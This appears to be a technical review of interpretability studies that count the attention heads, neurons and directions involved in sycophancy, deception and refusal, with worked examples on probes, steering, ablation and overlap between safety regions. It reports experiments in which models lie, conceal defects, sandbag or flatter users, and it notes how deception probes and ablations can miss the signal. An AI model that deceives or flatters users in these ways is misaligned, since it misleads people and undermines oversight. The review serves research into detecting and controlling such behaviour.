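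Retraining the neurons clearly reduced mirroring, the tendency of a model's position to follow the user's. It also reduced agreement on natural language processing research and philosophy. But agreement on politics rose in both models, from 50% to 80% and from 74% to 86%, although the paper's text lists politics among the improvements. Both models also became more accepting of delusional statements. On a separate set of 53 open-ended questions, the smaller model chose the sycophantic answer as often as before, and the larger one chose it more often.

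The drop to 50% in the smaller model is hard to interpret. A model would get that score if it ignored the user's opinion and judged the question on its merits, but also if it picked answers at random. The paper reports no general-ability scores that would help tell these apart.

A further comparison casts doubt on whether these neurons are special. The researchers repeated the selection with a probe trained on raw activations instead of dictionary features. Its largest weights were very different from the first probe's, yet retraining the neurons it picked had similar effects. In the larger model, agreement on NLP research fell to 80%, compared with 83% for the dictionary's neurons. In the smaller model, it fell to 50% with either selection. If two different selections both work, the success of one doesn't show where sycophancy is located. The study didn't retrain randomly chosen neurons,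 which would have been a useful control.

### Retraining attention heads

The older method comes from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), who did run that control on attention heads in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*. They studied what happens when a user challenges a correct answer with "Are you sure?" In Llama 2 13B, they replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's output from a conversation in which the user agreed, then measured how much less the model favored a reply that began with an apology.

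About 4% of attention heads had a noticeable effect on sycophancy. Replacing the outputs of the heads with the largest effects with average values cut the share of challenges that led to an apology from 100% to 18%. Accuracy after the challenge rose only from 30% to a little over 40%, so the heads affected apologies more than answers.

The researchers then retrained different numbers of heads and froze the rest of the model.

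| Heads retrained | Did not apologize | Kept a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 19% |
| Top 8 | 24% | 38% |
| Top 16 | 55% | 69% |
| Top 32 | 70% | 77% |
| Top 48 | 70% | 83% |
| Top 64 | 72% | 87% |
| 64 at random | 60% | 74% |

How many heads seem to matter depends on the measure. The apology measure stops improving at 32 heads, while the share of correct answers the model keeps when challenged is still rising at 64. In the last row, 64 random heads gave more than 80% of the improvement that the top 64 gave on both measures, though results varied between random sets. Choosing heads carefully still helps, since the top 16 did almost as well as 64 random ones. But training can evidently fix much of this behavior by changing heads that had little to do with causing it. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence of how many heads the original behavior used, and the same is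 probably true of neurons.

In the Gemma comparison, retraining 48 heads (23% of the smaller model's heads and 7% of the larger one's) barely changed agreement on NLP research and philosophy. This doesn't show that neurons are the better target, because the team trained the heads on "Are you sure?" disputes and the neurons on prompts in which the user states a false belief, which are closer to the opinion tests. Chen, Huang and colleagues had earlier found little transfer to the same tests in Llama 2 13B, where agreement on NLP research fell only from 86% to 84%.

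Detecting sycophancy in an attention head is different from retraining the head. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to recognize conversations in which a model drops a correct answer when challenged. In Gemma 3 4B, a probe on the residual stream was 99.6% accurate and a probe on an MLP was 97.3% accurate. Only a small group of heads, mostly in the middle layers, gave high accuracy. The labeled conversations differ in the model's second reply, so some of the probes may have been detecting an apology already in the text.

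Steering worked best in the attention heads, where the signal was least widespread. It reduced the share of correct answers that the model abandoned from 41% to 34% in Gemma and from 52% to 25% in Llama 3.2 3B. Steering Llama's MLPs or residual stream, using probes that looked equally accurate, did no better than adding a random direction to its heads, which lowered the share to 43%. The advantage of steering the heads shrank on other questions. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, it lowered Llama's rate from 64% to 59%, while instructing the model to stay truthful lowered it to 58%.

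### Is there one behavior to measure?

The attention heads that respond to a user's challenge may differ from those that respond to a user's opinion. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, using science questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly until the user suggested a wrong answer. They copied each head's output from a run without the suggestion into a run with it, and looked for heads that restored the right answer.

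Some of the most effective heads were in early layers, before the model's answer was fixed. Removing a few of them eliminated most of the sycophantic agreement and left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. Of the ten strongest early heads, eight were the same when the question had no multiple-choice options, when the user gave the opinion only after the model had answered, and when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. When the user just asked whether the model was sure, only four were the same. Several of the new heads carried information about the model's original answer, which suggests they help suppress it.

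So a count of heads based on challenges may miss many that matter for stated opinions. This could be another reason the 48 heads had so little effect on the opinion tests. The count also varies between models. Chen, Ying and colleagues report that the opinion signal is spread over more heads in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B than in Llama.

Some heads reduce sycophancy. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) silenced 13 of the 208 heads in Gemma 2 2B, and sycophantic agreement rose from 28% to 81%, while the model's accuracy at judging isolated statements went from 69% to 70%. These heads seem to carry a signal that the user's claim is wrong, which normally helps the model resist agreeing. A list of heads that "affect sycophancy" can therefore include both heads that cause it and heads that reduce it. Pandey also found that agreement on contested opinions, where there is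 no correct answer, involved many of the same heads but a nearly perpendicular direction.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, addressed the question most directly. They separated three behaviors:

- Sycophantic agreement: the model repeats a user's false claim although it knows the right answer.
- Genuine agreement: the model repeats a user's true claim.
- Sycophantic praise: the model flatters the user, for instance by calling a professor brilliant for asking what 18 − 12 is.

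A model counted as knowing an answer only if it clearly preferred that answer when no user had expressed a view and gave it in at least 80% of 50 attempts. For each behavior, the researchers computed difference-in-means directions on nine sets of arithmetic problems and simple facts, then extracted the main direction these had in common.

In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. This similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and rose somewhat after layer 30. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions throughout. The same pattern appeared in four other models with 4 billion to 70 billion weights.

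The directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement can have a cosine near zero without a mechanism specific to sycophancy. Suppose an activation has one coordinate for whether the reply agrees (1 or −1) and another for whether its content is true (1 or −1). Genuine agreement is (1, 1) and sycophantic agreement is (1, −1). If all four combinations are equally common, the difference-in-means directions point along those two vectors, which are at right angles. If early layers encode only agreement, both directions would point along (1, 0), with a cosine of 1. Two general signals, agreement and truth, would therefore reproduce the main pattern of a cosine near 1 in early layers and near 0 in later ones.

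The steering results in the main experiment have a similar weakness. Adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made the model accept more false claims without changing genuine agreement. Subtracting the direction for genuine agreement made it accept fewer true claims without changing sycophantic agreement. But a single mechanism controlling all agreement would produce the same results, because the unsteered model already accepted every true claim and almost no false ones. Strengthening that mechanism could only make the model accept more false claims, and weakening it could only make the model accept fewer true ones.

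A harder set of questions gives better evidence because the unsteered model accepted many false claims and few true ones, which left both rates room to change. Steering with the sycophantic direction lowered sycophantic agreement from 49.8% to 45.3% or raised it to 52.7%, depending on the sign, and changed genuine agreement by at most 0.2 points. Steering with the genuine direction raised genuine agreement from 6.2% to 9.1% and sycophantic agreement by 0.9 points. These effects are small, but they suggest that the two kinds of agreement have partly separate controls. The evidence for treating praise separately is stronger because its direction is distinct at every depth and steering with it had little effect on agreement in two of the three models tested.

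### Three modes of agreeing

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by apparent motive. They wrote system prompts for three characters who agree with people for different reasons. One wants to keep relationships warm (the affiliative mode), one wants to win approval (the ingratiating mode) and one wants to avoid conflict. A fourth, neutral character is honest. They then had Gemma 2 9B play each character in the same 948 situations, such as a manager asking for approval of misleading results.

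Because the situations matched, the researchers could subtract the neutral character's activation from each of the others:

deviation = activation in the mode − activation with the neutral character

They applied PCA to these deviations to find the directions that describe each mode, and tested them in two ways. For sufficiency, they ran the neutral character and added the part of the mode's average deviation that lies along the top directions:

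sufficiency = behavioral shift after adding the directions / full shift between neutral and mode

For necessity, they ran the sycophantic character, projected the directions out at the last token of the prompt, and measured how much the model's predictions for the next token changed:

necessity = (KL after removing the directions − KL after removing random ones) / (KL after zeroing the whole layer − KL after removing random ones)

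KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are the same. If the divergence is 1.1 after removing the directions, 0.5 after removing random ones, and 10 after zeroing the layer, necessity is (1.1 − 0.5)/(10 − 0.5), or about 0.06.

| Mode | Sufficiency, 8 directions, layer 18 (± standard deviation) | Necessity, 32 directions, layer 18 | Necessity, 32 directions, layer 22 |
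|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliative | 0.86 ± 2.30 | 0.001 | 0.063 |
| Ingratiating | 0.98 ± 0.34 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Conflict-avoidant | 0.40 ± 2.32 | 0.003 | 0.012 |

Eight directions were enough to produce nearly all of the ingratiating behavior, yet removing 32 had almost no effect. Another method of finding the directions raised the ingratiating mode's necessity at layer 22 to 0.068, still under 7% of the effect of zeroing the layer.

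Only the ingratiating result is a reliable measure of sufficiency. The conflict-avoidant score fell from 1.53 with four directions to 0.40 with eight and 0.12 with sixteen, and a real effect would be unlikely to vary that much. Jain and colleagues call the conflict-avoidant scores unreliable because this mode differs so little from the neutral character. The formula therefore divides by a number close to zero, so small changes in behavior produce huge scores.

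A component can have high sufficiency and low necessity if the model has a second source for the same signal, as with backup heads. Suppose layer 18 supplies a signal of 4 at the last token, an attention head in a later layer copies another 4 from the character description earlier in the prompt, and the model flatters the user whenever the total exceeds 3. Either source is enough to cause flattery, so removing only layer 18's signal doesn't stop it.

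- With the neutral character, the total is 0. Adding 4 at layer 18 produces flattery, so the directions are sufficient.
- With the ingratiating character, the total is 8. Removing the signal at layer 18 leaves 4, and the flattery continues, so the directions are not necessary.

The experiment does not rule out such a second source, because the researchers removed directions at one layer and one token while the character description stayed in the prompt. Layer 18 itself seems to have little backup, because after the team removed ten directions there, a new probe correctly labeled between 29% and 41% of each mode's examples, about what it would get by guessing among the three modes.

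But the necessity scores would be low even without any redundancy. Zeroing a layer wrecks the model's predictions in general, whereas removing a mode completely should only change its next-word predictions from a sycophantic character's to a neutral one's. Near the end of the network, the KL divergence between those predictions was just 0.05 to 0.11. The paper's results for groups of heads imply that zeroing a layer gives a divergence of roughly 1.6 to 3.6. Removing a mode entirely might therefore score only about 0.01 to 0.07, which is close to the range at layer 22. This is a rough calculation from separate experiments, but it means that a score below 7% doesn't show that 93% of the behavior survived. Generating whole replies after removing the mode and scoring how sycophantic they are would settle how much survived.

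### Does playing a character count as sycophancy?

These characters have instructions to please people, whereas ordinary sycophancy appears without anyone asking for it. The model's internal states for the four characters were perfectly separable from layer 14 on, but each character had its own fixed system prompt, so a probe could separate them just by detecting the prompt. The replies were much harder to tell apart. A language model choosing among these four characters and a fifth, strictly accurate one identified the character behind a reply 58% of the time overall, but only 19% of the time when it was the conflict-avoidant character.

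Jain and colleagues therefore wrote 80 scenarios without any character description. In 20 of them a vulnerable person wanted reassurance, in 20 agreement would bring some reward, in 20 a hostile person threatened retaliation, and the other 20 were neutral. A new probe distinguished the three kinds of pressure with 97% accuracy at layer 18, so the system prompt can't be the only source of the differences. But the scenarios also differ in content, and a probe that detects threats or promotions would do as well. The activations were recorded before the model replied, so the probe could succeed even if the model went on to disagree.

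A probe trained on the characters transferred poorly to these scenarios. At layer 18 it was right 35% of the time, against 33% for guessing. After correcting for the overall shift that a system prompt causes, its accuracy was 58% at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22. The average directions for the same mode in the two settings had cosine similarities of only 0.08 to 0.12. The character-driven and situation-driven states therefore overlap only slightly. The researchers measured sufficiency and necessity only with the characters, so the eight directions are an estimate of what Gemma needs to play an ingratiating person. Sycophancy that nobody asked for could need more directions or different ones.

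## How much of a network does deception involve?

Research on deception, like research on sycophancy, raises the question of whether instructed behavior resembles behavior that nobody requested. Many researchers tell a model to lie and look for the parts it uses, because such lies are easy to collect. Others give the model a motive and let it choose whether to lie. Together, these studies have linked deception to between 0.8% and 8.3% of a model's attention heads. Attempts to count the directions involved have been less conclusive, because the linear signs of deception differ between kinds of lies.

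Lies have no fixed wording, unlike refusals, which usually contain a stock phrase. For example, "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model knows the answer. Researchers establish what a model knows in different ways, so each count of the network components involved depends on a particular definition of deception.

### Heads that matter when a prompt tells the model to lie

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) asked Llama 2 70B Chat whether simple statements were true. They kept only statements that a much smaller model classified correctly with more than 85% confidence, so the larger model could almost certainly classify them correctly too. They called the model dishonest if its accuracy fell well below 50%. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a model that is nearly always wrong must be computing the answer and reversing it. On scientific facts,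 the model was right 96% of the time with its standard instructions and 4% with instructions to lie.

The team then copied the outputs of attention heads from an honest run into a lying run. Copying every head in layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy to about 64%. To find which heads mattered, they repeated the copying on 50 statements, leaving out one head at a time, and accuracy fell for 46 of the 320 heads. Copying only those 46, or 0.9% of the model's heads, raised accuracy to 83%.

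The same heads worked for other topics and lying prompts, but not equally well. With the original prompt, they closed 86% of the gap between lying and honest accuracy on scientific facts and 33% on inventions.

The figure of 46 is approximate. Campbell and colleagues considered only heads in the five layers, and they didn't copy 46 random heads for comparison. With 50 statements, a head could make the list by changing a single answer. Two heads that can replace each other could also both be missed. Like the safety neurons copied from one model to another, the 46 heads may only pass on a result computed earlier in the network and play no part in the decision to lie.

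Probes gave some independent support for the choice of layers. In the early layers, many probes that identified true statements in honest runs also worked in lying runs. After about layer 23, some probes were right only 10% of the time in lying runs, so the signal had reversed. The model may represent the truth first and then negate it, although the later probes could be detecting the answer it is about to give.

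Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, removed heads instead of replacing their outputs. They counted a wrong answer as a lie if the prompt gave the model a reason to lie, and as a hallucination if it didn't:

lying rate = 1 − share of true answers when the model has a reason to lie

hallucination rate = 1 − share of true answers otherwise

To avoid counting ignorance as lying, the experiment used questions that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong less than 10% of the time by default and more than 90% of the time when instructed to lie. It then used a greedy search to look for the attention heads whose removal reduced lying most. Setting 12 of the 1,024 heads (1.2%) to zero reduced the lying rate to about the hallucination rate.

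These heads may carry the instruction to lie and have nothing to do with lying itself. Before a chat model replies, it processes a few formatting tokens that mark the start of its turn. Huan and colleagues found that these tokens draw on the subject of the question around layer 10 and on words such as "lie" around layers 11 and 12. Blocking either route disrupted lying. But a model that can't use the word "lie" will simply answer the question. Zeroing the same 12 heads while asking for another unusual kind of answer, such as a rhyme, would help show whether they are specific to deception.

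The count also leaves out the MLPs. Zeroing the MLPs in roughly the first 15 layers at the formatting tokens often made the model tell the truth too.

### Heads that matter when a model chooses to deceive

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) put four reasoning models in five situations that reward deception, without telling them to lie. The situations include a card game called Bluff, a used-car sale and a salary negotiation. The rules of each situation define what counts as deception. A Bluff player deceives by misstating which cards it has played, and a car seller by concealing a known defect. These rules remove the need for a human judge, but some are crude. For example, a guide in a maze counts as deceptive whenever it recommends a move off the shortest path, even by mistake.

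The researchers looked for the sentence at which a model commits to deceiving. They cut off its written reasoning after a given sentence, had the model finish 50 times, and counted the deceptive endings:

jump at sentence k = deceptive share after sentence k − deceptive share after sentence k − 1

If 15 of 50 endings are deceptive before a sentence and 35 of 50 are deceptive after it, the jump is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Any jump above 0.3 counted as a commitment. Only 16% to 58% of deceptive responses contained a commitment, depending on the model, so the counts of attention heads come from sudden decisions to deceive and may not apply to gradual ones.

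At each commitment, the team replaced the outputs of selected heads with outputs from an honest continuation of the same text. They measured how far this lowered the geometric mean probability of the tokens in the deceptive sentence. Using examples from Bluff, they started with the top head and kept doubling the number of top heads replaced until this probability fell by at least half. They then tested the chosen heads on new Bluff examples and on the other situations.

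The table shows the reduction in probability, first for Bluff and then for the other situations. The random heads also received honest outputs. In the last column, the chosen heads received outputs from unrelated deceptive sentences.

| Model | Heads chosen | Chosen heads, honest outputs | Random heads | Chosen heads, unrelated deceptive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen 7B | 32 (4.1%) | 58% / 53% | 10% / 13% | 33% / 19% |
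| R1-Distill Qwen 14B | 64 (3.3%) | 53% / 48% | 14% / 11% | 34% / 21% |
| R1-Distill Llama 8B | 8 (0.8%) | 46% / 31% | 3% / 3% | 34% / 21% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 128 (8.3%) | 75% / 77% | 28% / 29% | 67% / 69% |

The chosen heads did clearly better than random ones in every model. The last column shows a harder test, which uses outputs from another deceptive sentence. These shouldn't suppress deception if the heads matter only because they separate honest plans from deceptive ones. In GPT-OSS 20B, they suppressed it almost as well as honest outputs did, which suggests that most of the effect there comes from disrupting the sentence. The two Qwen models provide the best evidence that the heads distinguish the two kinds of plan, especially outside Bluff, where honest outputs worked more than twice as well as deceptive ones.

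The counts are also coarse. Because the search doubled the number of heads at each step, a result of 32 means that 16 were too few, but 17 might have been enough.

Another weakness is that the measure covers only one sentence. Halving the probability of every token in a 20-token sentence makes the whole sentence about a million times less likely, yet the model can still choose the same plan and word it differently. Merrill and Srivastava checked behavior only in R1-Distill Qwen 7B, where they steered the chosen heads toward honesty for the first 50 tokens. Deceptive endings fell from 63% to 52%. They consider this drop a lower bound, since the model could return to deception once the steering stopped.

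### Are instructed and spontaneous lies alike?

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two kinds of deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt gave the model a fact and a user's question about it. Some prompts told the model to deceive or to be honest, while others only gave it a motive to deceive. For the second group, a language model judged whether each reply was honest, made something up (fabrication) or left something out (omission).

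The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception, measured over the reply, had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Squaring these values shows that about 27% of one direction's squared length lies along the other for fabrication, and about 19% for omission. The similarity rose when Luikham removed the direction that separates the two sets of prompts, so some of the difference between the deception directions comes from the prompts.

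Probes trained on spontaneous deception were 98% accurate on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception were at most 89% accurate on spontaneous deception, compared with 93% for a probe trained on spontaneous examples. The gap was much wider when probes classified the type of deception. A probe trained on instructed examples correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

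Steering showed the opposite asymmetry. Subtracting the instructed direction turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest replies, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction and 35% for random directions. Some of these fabrications were therefore easy to disrupt, and the test used few scenarios, but the two kinds of deception still seem to use some of the same parts of the network. Counting the parts involved in instructed lies probably captures some of those involved in spontaneous lies, but there is little reason to expect the totals to match.

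### Can researchers count the directions?

One way to try to measure this is iterative null-space projection, which repeatedly fits a linear classifier, projects out its direction, and fits a new classifier to what remains. Jiang recommends this cycle for ablation tests.

activation after k steps = Pₖ … P₂ P₁ x

Each P removes one classifier's direction. If no classifier works after two steps, the signal appears to have two dimensions.

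Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, applied this method to Mistral Small 3.1 24B. They trained classifiers on direct fabrications and tested them on four other sets, in which models lied about being human, a user's gender, the answers to hazardous questions, or whether they knew those answers. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, which is 0.5 for guessing.

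On the lies about being human, projection lowered the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.82 in a deeper layer and from 0.76 to 0.74 in an earlier one. On the other sets, the AUROC rose or fell by at most 0.02. Moustafa and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the signal is partly distributed, so projection removes only part of it. The evidence is weak because the ordinary classifier in the deeper layer scored just 0.56, 0.31 and 0.13 on the other three sets, which means it had not learned a direction that identified those lies.

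The number of steps can also overstate the number of dimensions. Suppose honest answers produce (0, 0) and lies produce (10, 0), so the signal has one dimension. A classifier might learn the slanted direction (0.6, 0.8) if something else accompanied the lies in its training examples. Projecting out this direction turns (10, 0) into (6.4, −4.8), which a second classifier can still tell apart from (0, 0). The procedure therefore takes two steps, although projecting out the difference in means would have removed the signal in one.

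Failure to transfer is better evidence that different lies involve different directions. The score of 0.13 came from models denying that they knew hazardous answers, and it means the classifier usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A classifier trained on part of that set, using activations from a follow-up question, reached 0.95. The models' activations therefore distinguished these lies from honest answers, but not along the direction learned from other lies.

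Dictionary features did not isolate deception any better than raw activations did. In Gemma 2 27B, Moustafa and colleagues compared classifiers trained on raw activations with classifiers trained on features from a dictionary of 131,072 features. This time the training examples also included omissions and exaggerations. Average AUROC on the four sets ranged from 0.46 to 0.66 for raw activations and from 0.42 to 0.67 for dictionary features.

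A deception classifier can transfer much better if it uses the right part of the activations. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained one on role-playing examples in Llama 3.1 8B. They split the activations into principal components and searched the first 100 for those that helped most on each of three other datasets. The AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.93 for lies about insider trading, with about 15 components, and from 0.61 to 0.83 for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), with about 14. On both datasets, the same number of high-variance components did much worse. The third dataset needed about eight components.

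This doesn't mean that deception has 8 to 15 dimensions. A linear classifier combines its inputs into one score, so it uses a single direction, however many components it takes to describe that direction. For example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) on a sheet of paper has two components with ordinary axes but only one if an axis points along it. Yoo and Skapars also chose the components using labeled examples from each target dataset, and they did not test whether the model uses those components.

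Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, reached a much smaller number by counting features. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it approximates an MLP's output from its input, so researchers can trace how features affect one another across layers. They hand-picked 112 features in Qwen3 4B, starting from words such as "hidden", and narrowed them to the ten that appeared most often. Two of these, labeled "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", had the most influence on the others. Suppressing that pair changed every deceptive response to a non-deceptive one, while suppressing other pairs from the ten changed 46% on average.

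Their definition of deception is unusual, however. The prompt gave the model a secret word and told it to hide the word, and any reply that didn't reveal it counted as deceptive, even though a model can keep a secret without misleading anyone. The control pairs also came from the same list of deception features, so they don't show what suppressing unrelated features would do. To suppress a feature, the researchers changed its strength from x to x − 5x = −4x, which goes beyond removing it. The experiment shows that suppressing two features this strongly can reverse the behavior, but not that the behavior depends on them.

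### Why few heads and many directions can both be right

A few heads can control a signal that later appears along many directions. Suppose one head outputs 4 whenever a model is about to lie. The next layer turns this into (4, 0) in a card game and (0, 4) in a sales conversation. A probe trained on the card game reads only the first coordinate, so it misses every lie in the sales conversation. Representing both kinds of lie therefore takes two directions, but silencing the one head stops both.

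Merrill and Srivastava's results are consistent with this. The heads they chose in Bluff also affected other situations, while probes on raw activations reached an AUROC of only 0.65 to 0.71 in a situation they weren't trained on. The small head counts and the scattered linear signal are compatible, but none of these researchers traced a signal from particular heads to particular directions, so it remains open whether both belong to the same mechanism.

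Detecting deception accurately doesn't show how much of the network produces it. A linear probe uses one direction whether one attention head or a thousand produced the lie, and it may be detecting something that only accompanies lying. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examined a dataset in which models deny knowing hazardous answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, checking only whether a reply denied knowledge, without using activations, gave an AUROC of 0.92. The AUROC range for random directions extended to 0.93.

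The team then kept only replies that read "I do not know the answer." They tested persona directions, which they had built by having the model play deceptive and honest characters. The three main ones scored at most 0.72, within the range for random directions, which now extended to 0.73. In Mistral, however, one persona direction exceeded the random range.

Al Zami and colleagues also built a knowledge direction by comparing 60 questions the model could answer with 60 that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denials. It scored 0.79 on the identical replies. It also exceeded the random range in Mistral and narrowly in Qwen, but not in Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies. The lies and honest denials were replies to different questions, so the direction may partly reflect differences between the questions. Even if it tracks knowledge, it could identify these lies without detecting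 any decision to deceive, because a denial counts as a lie whenever the model can answer the question.

The best place to detect deception can also differ from the best place to find a direction that changes it. In Luikham's experiments, probes for spontaneous deception were 93% accurate during the reply but only 53% accurate at the last token of the prompt, barely better than guessing. However, the directions that steered the model best came from that token.

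## How reliable are these measurements?

A footprint measurement is most useful if another team can repeat it and get a similar result. Many estimates for refusal, sycophancy and deception come from a single set of prompts, so they don't show whether other prompts would identify the same weights or neurons. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this for refusal in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* and found that the regions identified with different datasets overlapped only partially. However, their scores don't rule out a large core that stays the same across datasets. Removal experiments also have problems that changing the dataset can't reveal, such as backup components that hide the effect of a removal.

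### Ten datasets and four methods

Li and colleagues use the term "safety region" for any set of parts that a method picks out as responsible for safe behavior. They argue that a region should meet three criteria:

- Reliability: changing the region changes how the model responds to safety-related requests.
- Locality: changing the region leaves the model's other abilities intact.
- Convergent identifiability: different safety datasets lead to the same region, even if they cover different kinds of harm.

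Earlier studies had tested reliability and locality to some extent, but not convergent identifiability. Convergent identifiability matters to developers who want to freeze a region, because they need to know which weights to protect. Published results on freezing already conflict. The SafeNeuron and SafeLayer papers, whose methods are described below, reported that freezing preserves safety, whereas Wei and colleagues found that it doesn't stop fine-tuning attacks.

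The four methods work at different scales:

- SNIP and Wanda, the scores that Wei and colleagues used, rank individual weights.
- SafeNeuron ranks whole rows and columns of weight matrices by how much removing each one changes the model's activations. It keeps those that rank highly on every harmful request.
- NLSR trains a LoRA update that makes a model safer, reduces the update's rank, and keeps the largest 20% of its weights.
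- SafeLayer looks for a block of consecutive layers.

For the methods that rank parts, the team took the original dataset and added nine of the same size from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of harmful requests. The datasets had 128 examples each for SNIP and Wanda, 200 for SafeNeuron and 2,000 for NLSR. The researchers then extended IoU from two sets to all ten regions:

IoU = number of parts in all ten regions / number of parts in at least one region

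Identical regions would score 1. The team also repeated the calculation after removing the parts that the same method picked out on ordinary requests.

| Method | IoU of the ten regions | IoU without utility parts |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP, four models | 0.28 to 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.26 |
| Wanda, four models | 0.55 to 0.72 | 0.25 to 0.37 |
| SafeNeuron, four models | 0.48 to 0.62 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.39 and 0.45 | 0.08 and 0.09 |
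| NLSR, Mistral 7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |

NLSR's near-zero score is striking because all ten of its datasets came from the same collection. NLSR trains a new update for each dataset, so some of the variation may come from the training.

For the other methods, the original dataset came from a different source, and this affected the results. With SafeNeuron in Llama 3 8B, adding the last of the nine similar datasets lowered the IoU, computed without utility parts, by 3.3%. When the researchers reversed the order and added the original dataset last, the IoU fell by 23.7%. A team that drew all its datasets from one collection could therefore overestimate the stability of the region it identifies.

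The dataset's topic also matters. Li and colleagues built datasets that each covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. With SNIP and Wanda, datasets with more similar content gave regions that overlapped more. The correlations were 0.51 to 0.77, but they are imprecise because five categories give only ten pairs. With SafeNeuron, tested on 12 categories, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

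An attempt to reproduce SafeLayer's results failed. SafeLayer's first step finds roughly where a network starts to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and this worked consistently on all ten datasets. To find the exact boundaries, SafeLayer scales the weights in candidate layers up or down and counts how often the model refuses harmless requests. The original code for counting refusals was unavailable, and neither phrase matching nor a GPT-4 judge reproduced the published results. On new datasets, the number of refusals from Llama 2 peaked at several different layers, although the method assumes a single block of layers.

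### A low overlap can hide a large core

Li and colleagues don't compare their scores with chance. The following calculations, which are not in their paper, do so. Suppose each of n sets contains a random fraction q of the weights. A given weight is in every set with probability qⁿ and in at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, so

expected IoU ≈ qⁿ / (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

Ten random sets that each contain 1% of the weights would score about 10⁻¹⁹, so SNIP's lowest score for Llama 2 7B, 0.29, is far above chance. Even NLSR's score of 0.01 is far above chance, because ten random sets that each contain 20% of the weights would score about 10⁻⁷.

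Exceeding chance is a weak test, though. SNIP and Wanda both multiply by the size of the weight, which doesn't depend on the prompts, so ten datasets of cooking questions would probably also share many high-scoring weights. The sharp drop in overlap after removing utility parts suggests that much of the overlap isn't specific to safety. Ten harmless datasets would provide a better baseline than random sets.

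Ten regions can have an IoU of only 0.29 even when each shares 80% of its weights with all the others. Suppose each region has 100 weights, and 80 of these are the same in every region. If the other 20 appear in no other region, the regions contain 80 + 10 × 20 = 280 distinct weights, and the IoU is 80/280, or 0.29.

At the other extreme, every weight outside the core appears in nine of the ten regions. A core of 31 weights then leaves 69 others in each region, or 690 in total, which come from about 77 distinct weights because each appears nine times. The IoU is 31/(31 + 77), or again about 0.29. For ten regions of equal size with an IoU of J, the limits are

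smallest core = 10J / (9 + J)

largest core = 10J / (1 + 9J)

An IoU of 0.29 therefore means the common core could be from 31% to 80% of each region. At 0.72, the highest score in the study, the core must be between 74% and 96%. For NLSR in Mistral, the core can be at most 9%, so that region is unstable.

IoU also tends to fall as researchers add datasets, even if the core stays the same. In the example with 80 shared weights, the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67, for two regions, 0.29 for ten and 0.04 for a hundred, because each new region adds 20 weights to the union. A falling IoU is therefore weak evidence that the regions have no stable core.

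Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't find a stable, dataset-independent region. This is correct if "stable" means that every dataset picks out the same weights. But for most of the methods, their scores don't rule out a large core of weights shared by all the datasets. Even after they removed utility weights, the IoU for Llama 2 7B was 0.18 in one SNIP setting, which allows a core of 20% to 69% of each region if the regions are still about equal in size. Reporting the size of the core would narrow this range. Deleting the core and the rest of the regions separately would show which weights refusal depends on.

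### Backup paths can hide a component

Suppose a model has two paths for recognizing harmful requests, A and B, each using 2% of the neurons. Each path outputs 1 for a harmful request, and the model refuses if their outputs add up to at least 1.

| Experiment on a harmful request | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model intact | 2 | Refuses |
| Remove A | 1 | Refuses |
| Remove B | 1 | Refuses |
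| Remove both | 0 | Answers |
| Remove both, then restore A | 1 | Refuses |
| Remove both, then restore B | 1 | Refuses |

Removing one path at a time gives a measured footprint of zero for refusal. Restoring one path at a time gives 2% of the neurons, and removing both together gives 4%.

Backups are even harder to find if they are normally inactive. Suppose B outputs 1 only when A is missing. The table stays the same, except that the intact model's total becomes 1. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that a backup like this can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of the intact model.

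Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small scores "Mary" above "John" by a margin of 2.57. Three attention heads normally help produce this answer, yet removing all three changes the margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times the total damage of the separate removals.

Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by removing the known heads and measuring how much more each remaining head matters afterward. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with at most 67% for methods that use only the intact model. It still requires researchers to know the main components in advance.

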